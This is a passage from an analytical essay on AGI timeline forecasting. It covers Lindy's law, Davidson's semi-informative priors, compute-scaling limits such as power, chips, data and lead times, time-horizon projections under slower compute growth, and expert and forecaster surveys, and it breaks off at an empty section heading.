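Landmarks are easier to identify in hindsight. In 2017 the transformer was a new design for translating text, and few people would have counted it as a landmark. The next one may already have been published, or researchers in 2040 may decide that there has been none since 2017.

### How fast laboratories could switch

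Alexander doesn't expect a long delay between a new paradigm and its full effect. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says most of this time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train a brain-sized model. This is plausible for an algorithm that runs well on existing chips, but less so for one that needs different hardware.

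He also thinks laboratories could find the replacement quickly. As long as LLMs improve with scale, laboratories have no reason to risk trying anything else. If that improvement stops, he predicts "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have. Progress would then continue from where LLMs left off at the same rate, so extrapolating from LLMs might give the right date for AGI even if LLMs never become AGI.

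Readers reasonably objected that smaller companies have long been unable to afford to compete on scale, so they should already be trying the stored ideas. If those ideas were as good as Alexander assumes, some would probably have shown results by now. One reader thought this had just happened, and cited a new paper in which a small laboratory claimed that its method needed 100 to 1,000 times less data and computation. The reply was that the method would matter little if its performance levelled off below that of the best existing models.

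Another reader expected a stall to cause an economic crash and cut spending on data centres by orders of magnitude. The reply was that scaling had seemed to stall in 2024 and investors had waited to see what happened, though a stall of several years would be worse. Someone else doubted that a stall would be obvious. Laboratories can keep improving an old model with further training after larger pretraining runs stop helping, so the confusion about whether progress had stalled might last six to twelve months instead of a few.

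Alexander's account works best if LLMs stall. If they instead keep improving but permanently lack some ability, as Byrnes expects, investment in scale will remain worthwhile. By Alexander's reasoning, the laboratories would then have no reason to turn to their stored proposals.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Lindy's law is closely related to a rule Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If all you know is that the sun has risen on N days out of N, the rule gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2). The same rule can be applied to years in which nobody built AGI. After the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, it gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Lindy's law also gives 20%, from 16/(64 + 16).

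*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) argued that this estimate is far too high. It defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of work and 91% within ten years. But ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and anyone could have known this before the work began. Davidson compares the mistake to seeing a month-old building and expecting it to stand for only one more month.

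His remedy is to choose a realistic *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first year of work succeeds. If this is 1/(f + 1), then after *a* years of failure the chance of success within *t* more years is

t/(a + t + f).

This is Lindy's law with *f* imaginary years of failure added to the record. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, *f* is 299 and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 16/379, or 4.2%.

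Davidson looked for a sensible value in four groups of comparable cases, known as reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50, with a conservative estimate of 1/300 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
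| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considers the top row the most informative. It rests on 11 past achievements with a median completion time of 75 years, which he adjusted because a list of successes makes research look easier than it is. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

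Davidson's rule has another adjustable number, which controls how quickly failure should lower the estimated chance of success. It is 1 in Lindy's law and the formula above, and Davidson considers anything from 0.5 to 1 reasonable for AGI. At 0.5, Lindy's law becomes 1 − √(a/(a + t)). Alexander's 52% then drops to 30%, his 38% to 21%, and the median wait for a transformer-sized advance rises from nine years to 27.

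### Years, researchers or computation

Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done so far as a "trial", instead of each calendar year. He assumed that a research field normally grows 4.3% a year and that AI grows 11%, based on the number of published papers. At those rates, one calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half normal years. The 64 years of failure become 159, the 16 years to 2036 become 40, and the chance of AGI by then becomes 40/(159 + 40 + 299), or 8%.

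He also counted every 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run, which was growing even faster.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave the three versions equal initial weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and then shifted weight away from versions that assigned more probability to AGI before 2020. This gave him an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% under other plausible inputs. For 2100 he got 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%, which is the estimate that now applies.

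Some of his inputs are out of date. His cautious assumption about spending and prices implies that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5e26 FLOP, but Grok 4 used nearly that much in 2025. Almost all the trials he expected over 16 years under this assumption took place in five, without producing AGI.

Davidson deliberately ignored everything AI systems can do when making this estimate. For most forecasters this is a serious omission, since LLMs have improved so much since 2021. It matters less to someone who assumes a plateau and thinks LLMs are off the path to AGI, because that person already considers LLM progress weak evidence of how close AGI is. If LLMs turn out to be a large part of what AGI requires, the estimate is too low even if they plateau.

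### Choosing the comparison

A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* objected that the same reasoning should apply to other technologies, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Few people would give each of these the same odds as AGI. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection. He got his upper limit of 1/100 by guessing that researchers were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that, on average, fewer than one would arrive every two decades. But he says he puts little trust in the exact numbers.

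A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's model, went further and called the method useless, because the "first trial" of AI research isn't a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. Forecasters can avoid the phrase by asking about a longer period, since a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of work. People can at least argue about that chance, though they still have to estimate it by judgement.

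The starting date is less of a problem for Davidson than for Alexander. Wyeth's remark that neuroscience is an old field suggests starting well before 1956, and the joke about the year 302026 takes the same idea to an extreme. Davidson answers that much less research happened in an ancient year than in a modern one. He weighted the years since 5000 BC by population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that the years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern years. Including them lowers his 4.2% only to about 3%, because his calculation already includes 299 imaginary failures.

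### More researchers and harder ideas

Alexander argues that even if the easy ideas are gone, the time between advances should stay about constant, because fields usually gain researchers as ideas get harder to find and the two effects roughly cancel. He expects the next paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI itself may soon contribute to the research.

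Davidson's model supports the first part of this. It assumes that each 1% increase in total research has the same chance of producing AGI, so the number of researchers has to keep growing just to keep the annual chance from falling faster. But the model doesn't support Alexander's conclusion that fast growth shortens the wait. If every year since 2017 counts as two and a half normal years, then so does every future year, and multiplying both *a* and *t* by 2.5 leaves t/(a + t) unchanged. Faster growth raised Davidson's estimate because his 299 imaginary years stayed fixed. Growth would have to speed up further to shorten the wait that Lindy's law predicts, and Alexander expects it to if AI takes over some of the research.

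Growth in research could also slow down. Davidson notes that the number of researchers can't grow by 11% a year forever. Once it levels off, each further 1% increase in total research takes longer than the last. If LLMs stall and investors lose interest, the number of researchers might level off sooner.

A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* made a different argument from the growing number of people who think about AGI timelines. If that number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of those people will live within the last doubling. A randomly chosen one should therefore expect AGI within about one doubling, or six to seven years at 11% growth. But this argument gives the same short wait at any point in the growth, so it would have been just as convincing decades ago.

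### One breakthrough or several

Alexander's percentages are for one advance. If AGI needs two transformer-sized advances, and researchers look for both at once and independently, the chance of having both by the end of 2035 is 52% squared, or 27%. For three it is 14%. The chance is lower if one search can't start until another has finished.

Davidson did a similar calculation with Laplace's generous rule, and assumed that researchers had sought each missing idea since 1956:

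| Breakthroughs still missing in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

These numbers depend on the breakthroughs being completely independent. Even if researchers had already made 997 out of 1,000, the model would treat the last three as no easier than before. In reality, one breakthrough often makes the next easier.

The total number of steps needed for AGI affects the forecast much less than the number left. Davidson compared his basic model with versions in which AGI requires two or 100 separate achievements, keeping the chance of AGI within the first century of work the same. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with 100. It rose because requiring many steps makes early success nearly impossible, which shifts probability to later decades. But a forecaster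 who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived can't tell whether one step remains or 50. Someone who claims to know that several remain, as Benson-Tilsen does, should give a probability well below Davidson's, while someone who thinks only continual learning is missing can give a higher one.

### A new paradigm may not be AGI

Even if Alexander is right about when the next paradigm will arrive, it might not produce AGI. If large language models plateau, all six landmarks on his list fell short, and Laplace's rule gives the seventh a 1 in 8 chance of being enough. If scaling up also takes three years, AGI by the end of 2035 requires a transformer-sized advance by the end of 2032, which has a 42% chance under Lindy's law. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 5%, which happens to be close to Davidson's 4.6%.

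The 1 in 8 estimate is very rough. The landmarks vary a lot in size, several are parts of the same approach, and the calculation leaves out the chance that two new paradigms arrive before 2036. A learning algorithm copied from the cortex should also get much better odds than 1 in 8, because the cortex's algorithm is known to work, while a more efficient replacement for the transformer might get worse odds.

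## Forecasts from the growth of computation

Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15% when he counted growth in computation instead of calendar years. Other forecasters assume that AGI needs some unknown amount of computation, and that the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude developers cover in that year. Developers can't keep multiplying their spending, so these models give high odds until about 2030 and much lower odds afterwards. The lower odds apply to the later 2030s, even though brain-scale experiments should be cheaper then than before.

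### "This decade or bust"

Carl Shulman set out the basic reasoning in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which Benson-Tilsen was answering. AGI presumably takes more computation than a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute, which is roughly what early AI researchers had. It should take less than a brute-force copy of evolution, because engineers can avoid evolution's most obvious waste. In the 2000s Shulman would have spread his probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude between these two bounds.

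The computation used in the largest experiments has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little over half of that growth came before 2010, so the pace since then has been about four times as fast. Shulman expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining distance in about ten years. Someone who thinks AGI is possible, and who starts by spreading their probability evenly over that distance, would then put about half of it on those ten years.

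Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used to think it was a mistake to treat this decade as special, but changed his mind after deciding that people should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude AGI needs, not how many years. He estimated that better algorithms and more hardware would together deliver about five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4. Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 per decade in its best years.

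He thinks most of this growth can happen only once. A company can go from spending $1 million on a model to building a $100 billion cluster, but after that its budget can't grow much faster than the economy. Chip designers can specialise their chips for AI and shorten the number formats, but eventually nothing is left to specialise. Once AI companies have hired most of the best scientists, few are left to hire. He therefore expects a "slow slog" after the early 2030s.

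Aschenbrenner concludes that the single most likely year for AGI is late this decade, but he grants that reasonable people can disagree about the median. A forecaster who accepts everything he says about growth but thinks AGI is very hard could still have a median decades away.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes a similar case from a more sceptical starting point. He notes that training computation has grown more than fourfold a year and can't keep doing so past 2030, because of limits on chips, power and the share of the economy that goes into training. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, and researchers will have found the easy improvements, "at least under the deep learning paradigm". That qualification matters here because the plateau hypothesis is about what happens when a paradigm stops producing progress. Patel gives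 even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and he sees no obvious way to add this ability to current models.

The most detailed version is *The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025), by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd argues that either AI will earn enough to pay for its next round of training and do enough research to make up for the shortage of human researchers, or growth will slow between about 2028 and 2032. He gives the two outcomes roughly even odds, though he says his estimate moves between 30% and 80% from day to day. He mostly uses "AGI" to mean AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research, which is a lower bar than doing all intellectual work.

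Todd's example of the slowdown is too pessimistic. He writes that if computation and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of threefold, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. But that change would make the leap take only 2.7 times as long, or about seven years. His figure is roughly right only if 50% is the combined growth rate of computation and efficiency.

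### Odds per order of magnitude

A simple calculation shows how this kind of model works. Suppose that the computation AGI needs is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 1e24 FLOP, about one human lifetime, and 1e41 FLOP, the evolution anchor. Suppose also that 5e26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, has proved too little. That leaves 41 − 26.7 = 14.3 orders of magnitude, and

chance of AGI in the next year = log₁₀(yearly growth) ÷ 14.3.

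If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it covers 0.70 orders of magnitude and the chance is 4.9%. If it grows 1.4-fold, it covers 0.15 and the chance is 1.0%. Better chips alone would provide about 1.4-fold growth if budgets stopped rising.

The upper end of the range is debatable, and moving it changes the odds a lot:

| Most that AGI could need | Yearly chance at fivefold growth | Yearly chance at 1.4-fold growth |
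|---|---|---|
| 1e41 FLOP | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1e35 FLOP | 8.4% | 1.8% |
| 1e30 FLOP | 21% | 4.4% |

One year of fast growth equals 4.8 years of slow growth in every row, because the ratio depends only on the two growth rates. People who disagree about how hard AGI is can therefore still agree that the odds drop when growth slows.

With the widest range, four years of fivefold annual growth from the end of 2026 would give a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The next ten years, at 1.4-fold annual growth, would add only 10 percentage points, leaving 70% for after 2040. Better algorithms raise the chance of AGI in a given year because they achieve more with each FLOP. If efficiency also triples every year, each year of fivefold growth adds about 8 percentage points. But the odds still fall if algorithmic progress slows too.

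### What the failed runs tested

Grok 4, like GPT-4, is an LLM, so its failure to become AGI rules out requirements below 5e26 FLOP only for LLMs. The calculation nevertheless rules them out for every kind of AI.

This is a serious flaw for someone who assumes a plateau. The largest test of an unconventional algorithm may have used 1e20 FLOP or less, so nearly all of the range is still untested for such algorithms. If somebody found a promising one in 2033, a large company could run it at 5e26 FLOP within months on chips it already had, covering six or seven orders of magnitude at once. The odds of AGI in that year would depend on the odds of finding the algorithm, and hardly at all on how much the largest run grew from 2032 to 2033.

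Todd argues that slower growth in computation also lowers the chance of discovering a new paradigm, because researchers can run fewer experiments than they otherwise would and can't search for algorithms by brute force. Slower growth would also delay any ideas whose value becomes clear only in very large runs. The "bust" therefore still partly applies if language models plateau, but much less than the calculation implies.

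### How long fast growth can last

The claim that growth must slow around 2030 is now a few years old, and companies have since spent far more than most people expected. Most measures of growth were still high in late 2026:

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading models, since 2020 | 4.8-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computation | 4-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
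| OpenAI's spending on computation | 3-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

The spending figures are from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which tracks the inputs to AI. The third row gives Epoch AI's finding that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months.

The growth in the first row can't continue for long. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, about a third of the growth in training computation came from longer training runs, and developers are unlikely to extend runs much beyond a year. Once runs stop getting longer, growth falls to roughly threefold a year unless companies build clusters faster or train across several sites at once.

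The last row limits all the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computation in 2025, so their use can grow faster than the world's supply for a while as they take a larger share. If their use grows 3.5-fold a year and the supply 2.6-fold, a 25% share becomes 100% in under five years, or around 2030. In a 2026 interview titled *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel predicts a faster shift. Once their share can't rise any further, the leading companies can grow only as fast as chip production. Growth in sales of new capacity had already slowed from sixfold in 2023, though Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown since 2024.

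**Money.** In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put that year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, which still wasn't enough to meet demand. A month later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* described AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. If chips improve by 45% a year for the same money, growing capacity 2.5-fold a year requires spending to grow about 1.7-fold a year. Spending would then rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to between $8 and $9 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of world output. Companies might sustain such growth for another year or two, but four years seems unlikely unless AI has already transformed the economy.

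There are early signs of financial strain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would force them to borrow or draw down savings. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's construction plans and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth at the frontier. In the longer run, revenue has to justify the spending. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes how growth usually falls as an industry matures, from threefold a year to twofold, then 50%, then 20–30%.

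**Power and chips.** AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. Todd estimated in 2025 that AI chips would use more than 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take more than 40%. He also thought that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many as it did then, partly by making fewer phone chips. He thought fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. War or blockade could bring the limit forward. Epoch AI judged in *Our latest work* that a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz in spring 2026 probably wouldn't derail construction but could slow new data centres and investment from the Gulf.

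**Data.** *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis, estimates that a model which uses only a small part of its network for each token might learn best from about 240 tokens per active parameter. By the usual rule of thumb, a run of 4e27 FLOP would then need 1.7 trillion active parameters and 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including the junk. Developers can reuse text about five times without much harm, which would provide enough for this run but not for one of 3e29 FLOP, which would need about 3,500 trillion tokens. They could also add images, audio and video. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that these might triple the available data, and that chip production would allow runs of between 1e29 and 5e30 FLOP by 2030. Four more years of fivefold growth would lead to 3e29 FLOP, near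 the bottom of that range.

**Lead times.** Larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer to see whether the last one paid off. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates the delays:

| What a company has to do | Investment in computation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
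| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year. At the growth rate of 2025, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth of computing equipment around 2030, but longer lead times move that to about 2035. This estimate is rough, because xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, a small fraction of the usual time, and a government in a hurry could remove other delays. Spending by the leading companies also tripled or quadrupled in the year after Epoch AI predicted that growth would slow "soon". This evidence doesn't refute the argument that growth has to ease at some point between 2028 and the early 2030s, but it does count against predictions that growth would ease by 2026.

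### What slower growth would do to LLMs

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay LLMs. They used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on the computation used for training, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Efficiency improves when researchers run experiments, which use a further amount of computation, E:

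rate of improvement in A ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ × Eᵏ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon settles into growing k/β times as fast as E. Suppose training and experiments also keep the same shares of a company's research computation. Then

growth of horizon = s × (1 + k/β) × growth of research computation,

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when C × A rises by 1%.

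From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's research computation both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this is possible only if s is also constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computation. If computation grows half as fast, a horizon that used to double every 7 months will double every 14.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether s is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in a family share algorithms. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how computation was divided between model size and data. The curve flattened a little for the largest models. The researchers call the result consistent with the theory but not decisive.

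For future years, they used OpenAI's forecasts of its computing costs up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that these costs would then keep growing at their 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's computation stays close to the old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

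| Length of task | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, if larger models bring diminishing returns | 50% | 7 years |

Longer tasks and higher success rates are delayed more because models reach them later, after more of the slow period has passed. The last row uses a version of the model that assumes the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. This assumption turns a short delay into a long one, so the results are very sensitive to a slight bend in a curve based on 30 data points.

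The model also assumes that experiments are limited by computation and not by the number or talent of researchers. This assumption rules out a runaway process in which AI researchers keep improving algorithms on the same hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, finds the case that a lack of computation would prevent such a process unconvincing. Human researchers make less difference to the model. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, halving the growth of computation slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

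Spending in 2026 fits the early part of the projection. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computation that year, up from a yearly rate of roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. The comparison is rough because these totals include the cost of serving customers, which the paper leaves out, and because GPU rents rose, so a dollar bought less computation than the paper assumes. The delays come almost entirely from the period after 2028, where the only input is OpenAI's 2025 forecast. If OpenAI has since raised its plans for those years, the delays will be shorter.

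Models have also improved faster than the paper's seven-month trend. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours by May 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, so even at the old pace models would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2028, around the time the projected slowdown starts. That would remove most of the four-year delay for that milestone. A slowdown would instead delay when models can do tasks that take a year or more, such as running the company in Byrnes's definition of AGI.

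### Brain-scale runs after the boom

If LLMs plateau for reasons other than a shortage of computation, a longer time horizon may never lead to AGI, and the slowdown in computation growth matters mainly because it affects the search for another approach. That search doesn't need ever larger runs. A run of 3e23 FLOP falls in the first row of Epoch AI's table of lead times, which includes everything a researcher can do on rented chips. Even if the world had stopped building bigger clusters by 2034, someone with a new idea could use the existing ones without waiting for a new power plant or chip factory.

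The odds of a discovery may depend either on how many experiments people run each year or on how fast that number is growing. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of brain-scale experiments grows 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030 and then stays level for ten years.

If every experiment has the same small chance of revealing the missing idea, the chance of finding it each year stays at its 2030 level, the highest up to then. Researchers would run six times as many experiments from 2031 to 2040 as in all earlier years combined, so the 2030s would be much more promising than the 2020s, as the argument from cheap experiments requires.

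Davidson's model is less favourable to the 2030s, because it gives each 1% increase in the *total* number of experiments the same chance of success. The yearly odds then fall by about half in 2031 and by 90% by 2040. The whole level decade would add only about as much chance of success as two years of the boom, which is close to "this decade or bust" even though success here doesn't depend on larger runs.

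Past discoveries suggest that something between the two is right. The cost of developing a new idea in Barnett's catalogue nearly doubled every year, so within a single paradigm later experiments seem to be worth less than earlier ones. But those ideas were all improvements to LLMs, and researchers have run very few brain-scale experiments on anything else. The best ideas for other kinds of algorithm may still be untried, in which case the next several thousand experiments could be nearly as valuable as the first.

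Falling prices also keep the odds of AGI from dropping as far once the spending boom ends. If budgets stay level after 2030 but each dollar buys 40% more runs every year, the yearly odds in Davidson's model settle at a little over a third of their level during the boom, instead of falling towards zero. That makes AGI more likely in the early 2030s than in the late 2030s, but leaves a good deal of probability for both.

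## Surveys, stated forecasts and how to combine them

Experts have given many dates for AGI, but nearly all are unconditional. The experts were averaging, usually without saying so, over futures in which LLMs are enough to reach AGI and futures in which they aren't. A reader who wants a forecast for the plateau case has to infer it from these dates or find one of the few experts who gave it directly.

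### Whether current methods are enough

The best-known figure comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the people surveyed, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the 24 researchers behind the report also concluded that current systems struggle to plan far ahead, can't learn continuously and lack the structured memory of events that people have.

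The 76% may not describe all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer. Only 31%, about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI. If about as many answered the AGI questions, chance alone could move the result by seven points either way. People with strong views on AGI were probably also more likely to answer those questions.

"Current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, so doubts that LLMs alone will reach AGI should be at least as common. But the question was only about scaling, so a researcher could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting an LLM trained differently to become AGI. Much of the progress since the survey has come from new training methods.

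Nor is 76% the probability of a plateau, because it is a share of people, each of whom may be unsure. Suppose the doubters each give scaling a 25% chance of success and everyone else gives it 75%. The average is

0.76 × 25% + 0.24 × 75% = 37%,

so the group as a whole would put the chance that scaling fails at 63%.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller survey, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026 about both methods and dates for AGI. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are enough, and 26.2% said that they might be.

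Many of the people who said that AGI needs a breakthrough also gave early dates. Of all respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The other 34% gave later dates or none. Even if all of them were among the 52.4% who thought a breakthrough necessary, that leaves at least 18.4% of respondents who thought so and also said that AGI already exists or will within five years. They make up at least 19 of the 54 people in the breakthrough group, or about a third.

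Those 19 answers are the closest these surveys come to supporting AGI soon after LLMs fall short, but the support is very weak. The sample is small, the definition is loose enough that a fifth of respondents think current systems meet it, and some of the 19 may have been thinking of a breakthrough that improves LLMs instead of replacing them.

### When researchers expect AGI

AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers about AI timelines since 2016, conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited authors from six leading conferences and journals, using 19,874 email addresses. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The main question was when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.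 Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2042. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, or 56 years later. This makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every job. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the answers differ so much, though the definitions and how it framed the questions may explain part of the gap. The gap appeared again in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents, and was even larger, at about 69 years.

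The sample may also be skewed in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers were also almost two years old at publication. The forecast date had moved five years closer between the previous two rounds, so a new survey might well produce an earlier date.

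The published curves involve some judgement too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three points, each pairing a year with a probability. An analyst has to fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. If three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 5%, 10% and 60%, the mean is 25% and the median is 10%, and neither is obviously the right summary of the group.

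In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported results from a standing panel that includes computer scientists, economists and people who work on AI policy. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available product that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The product must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

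The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives rough unconditional figures of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

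These experts were predicting what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting AGI. The institute once asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. It first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the text after readers objected. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 23% of colleagues to disagree, would have given the same answer.

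*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's paper, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts, neither of which can be seen from a single median.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two popular questions on general AI. In July 2026, about 1,800 people put "weakly general" AI in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the first general AI system in October 2032. The second question's definition requires some robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls this definition both too strict and not strict enough, since an AI could do remote office work without meeting it, or meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights. Forecasters on the site also seem to be unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median chance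 of only 25% that AI would meet the same definition by 2048.

The earliest dates come from people who extrapolate from LLMs. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

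| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
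| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |

### What unconditional dates imply about a plateau

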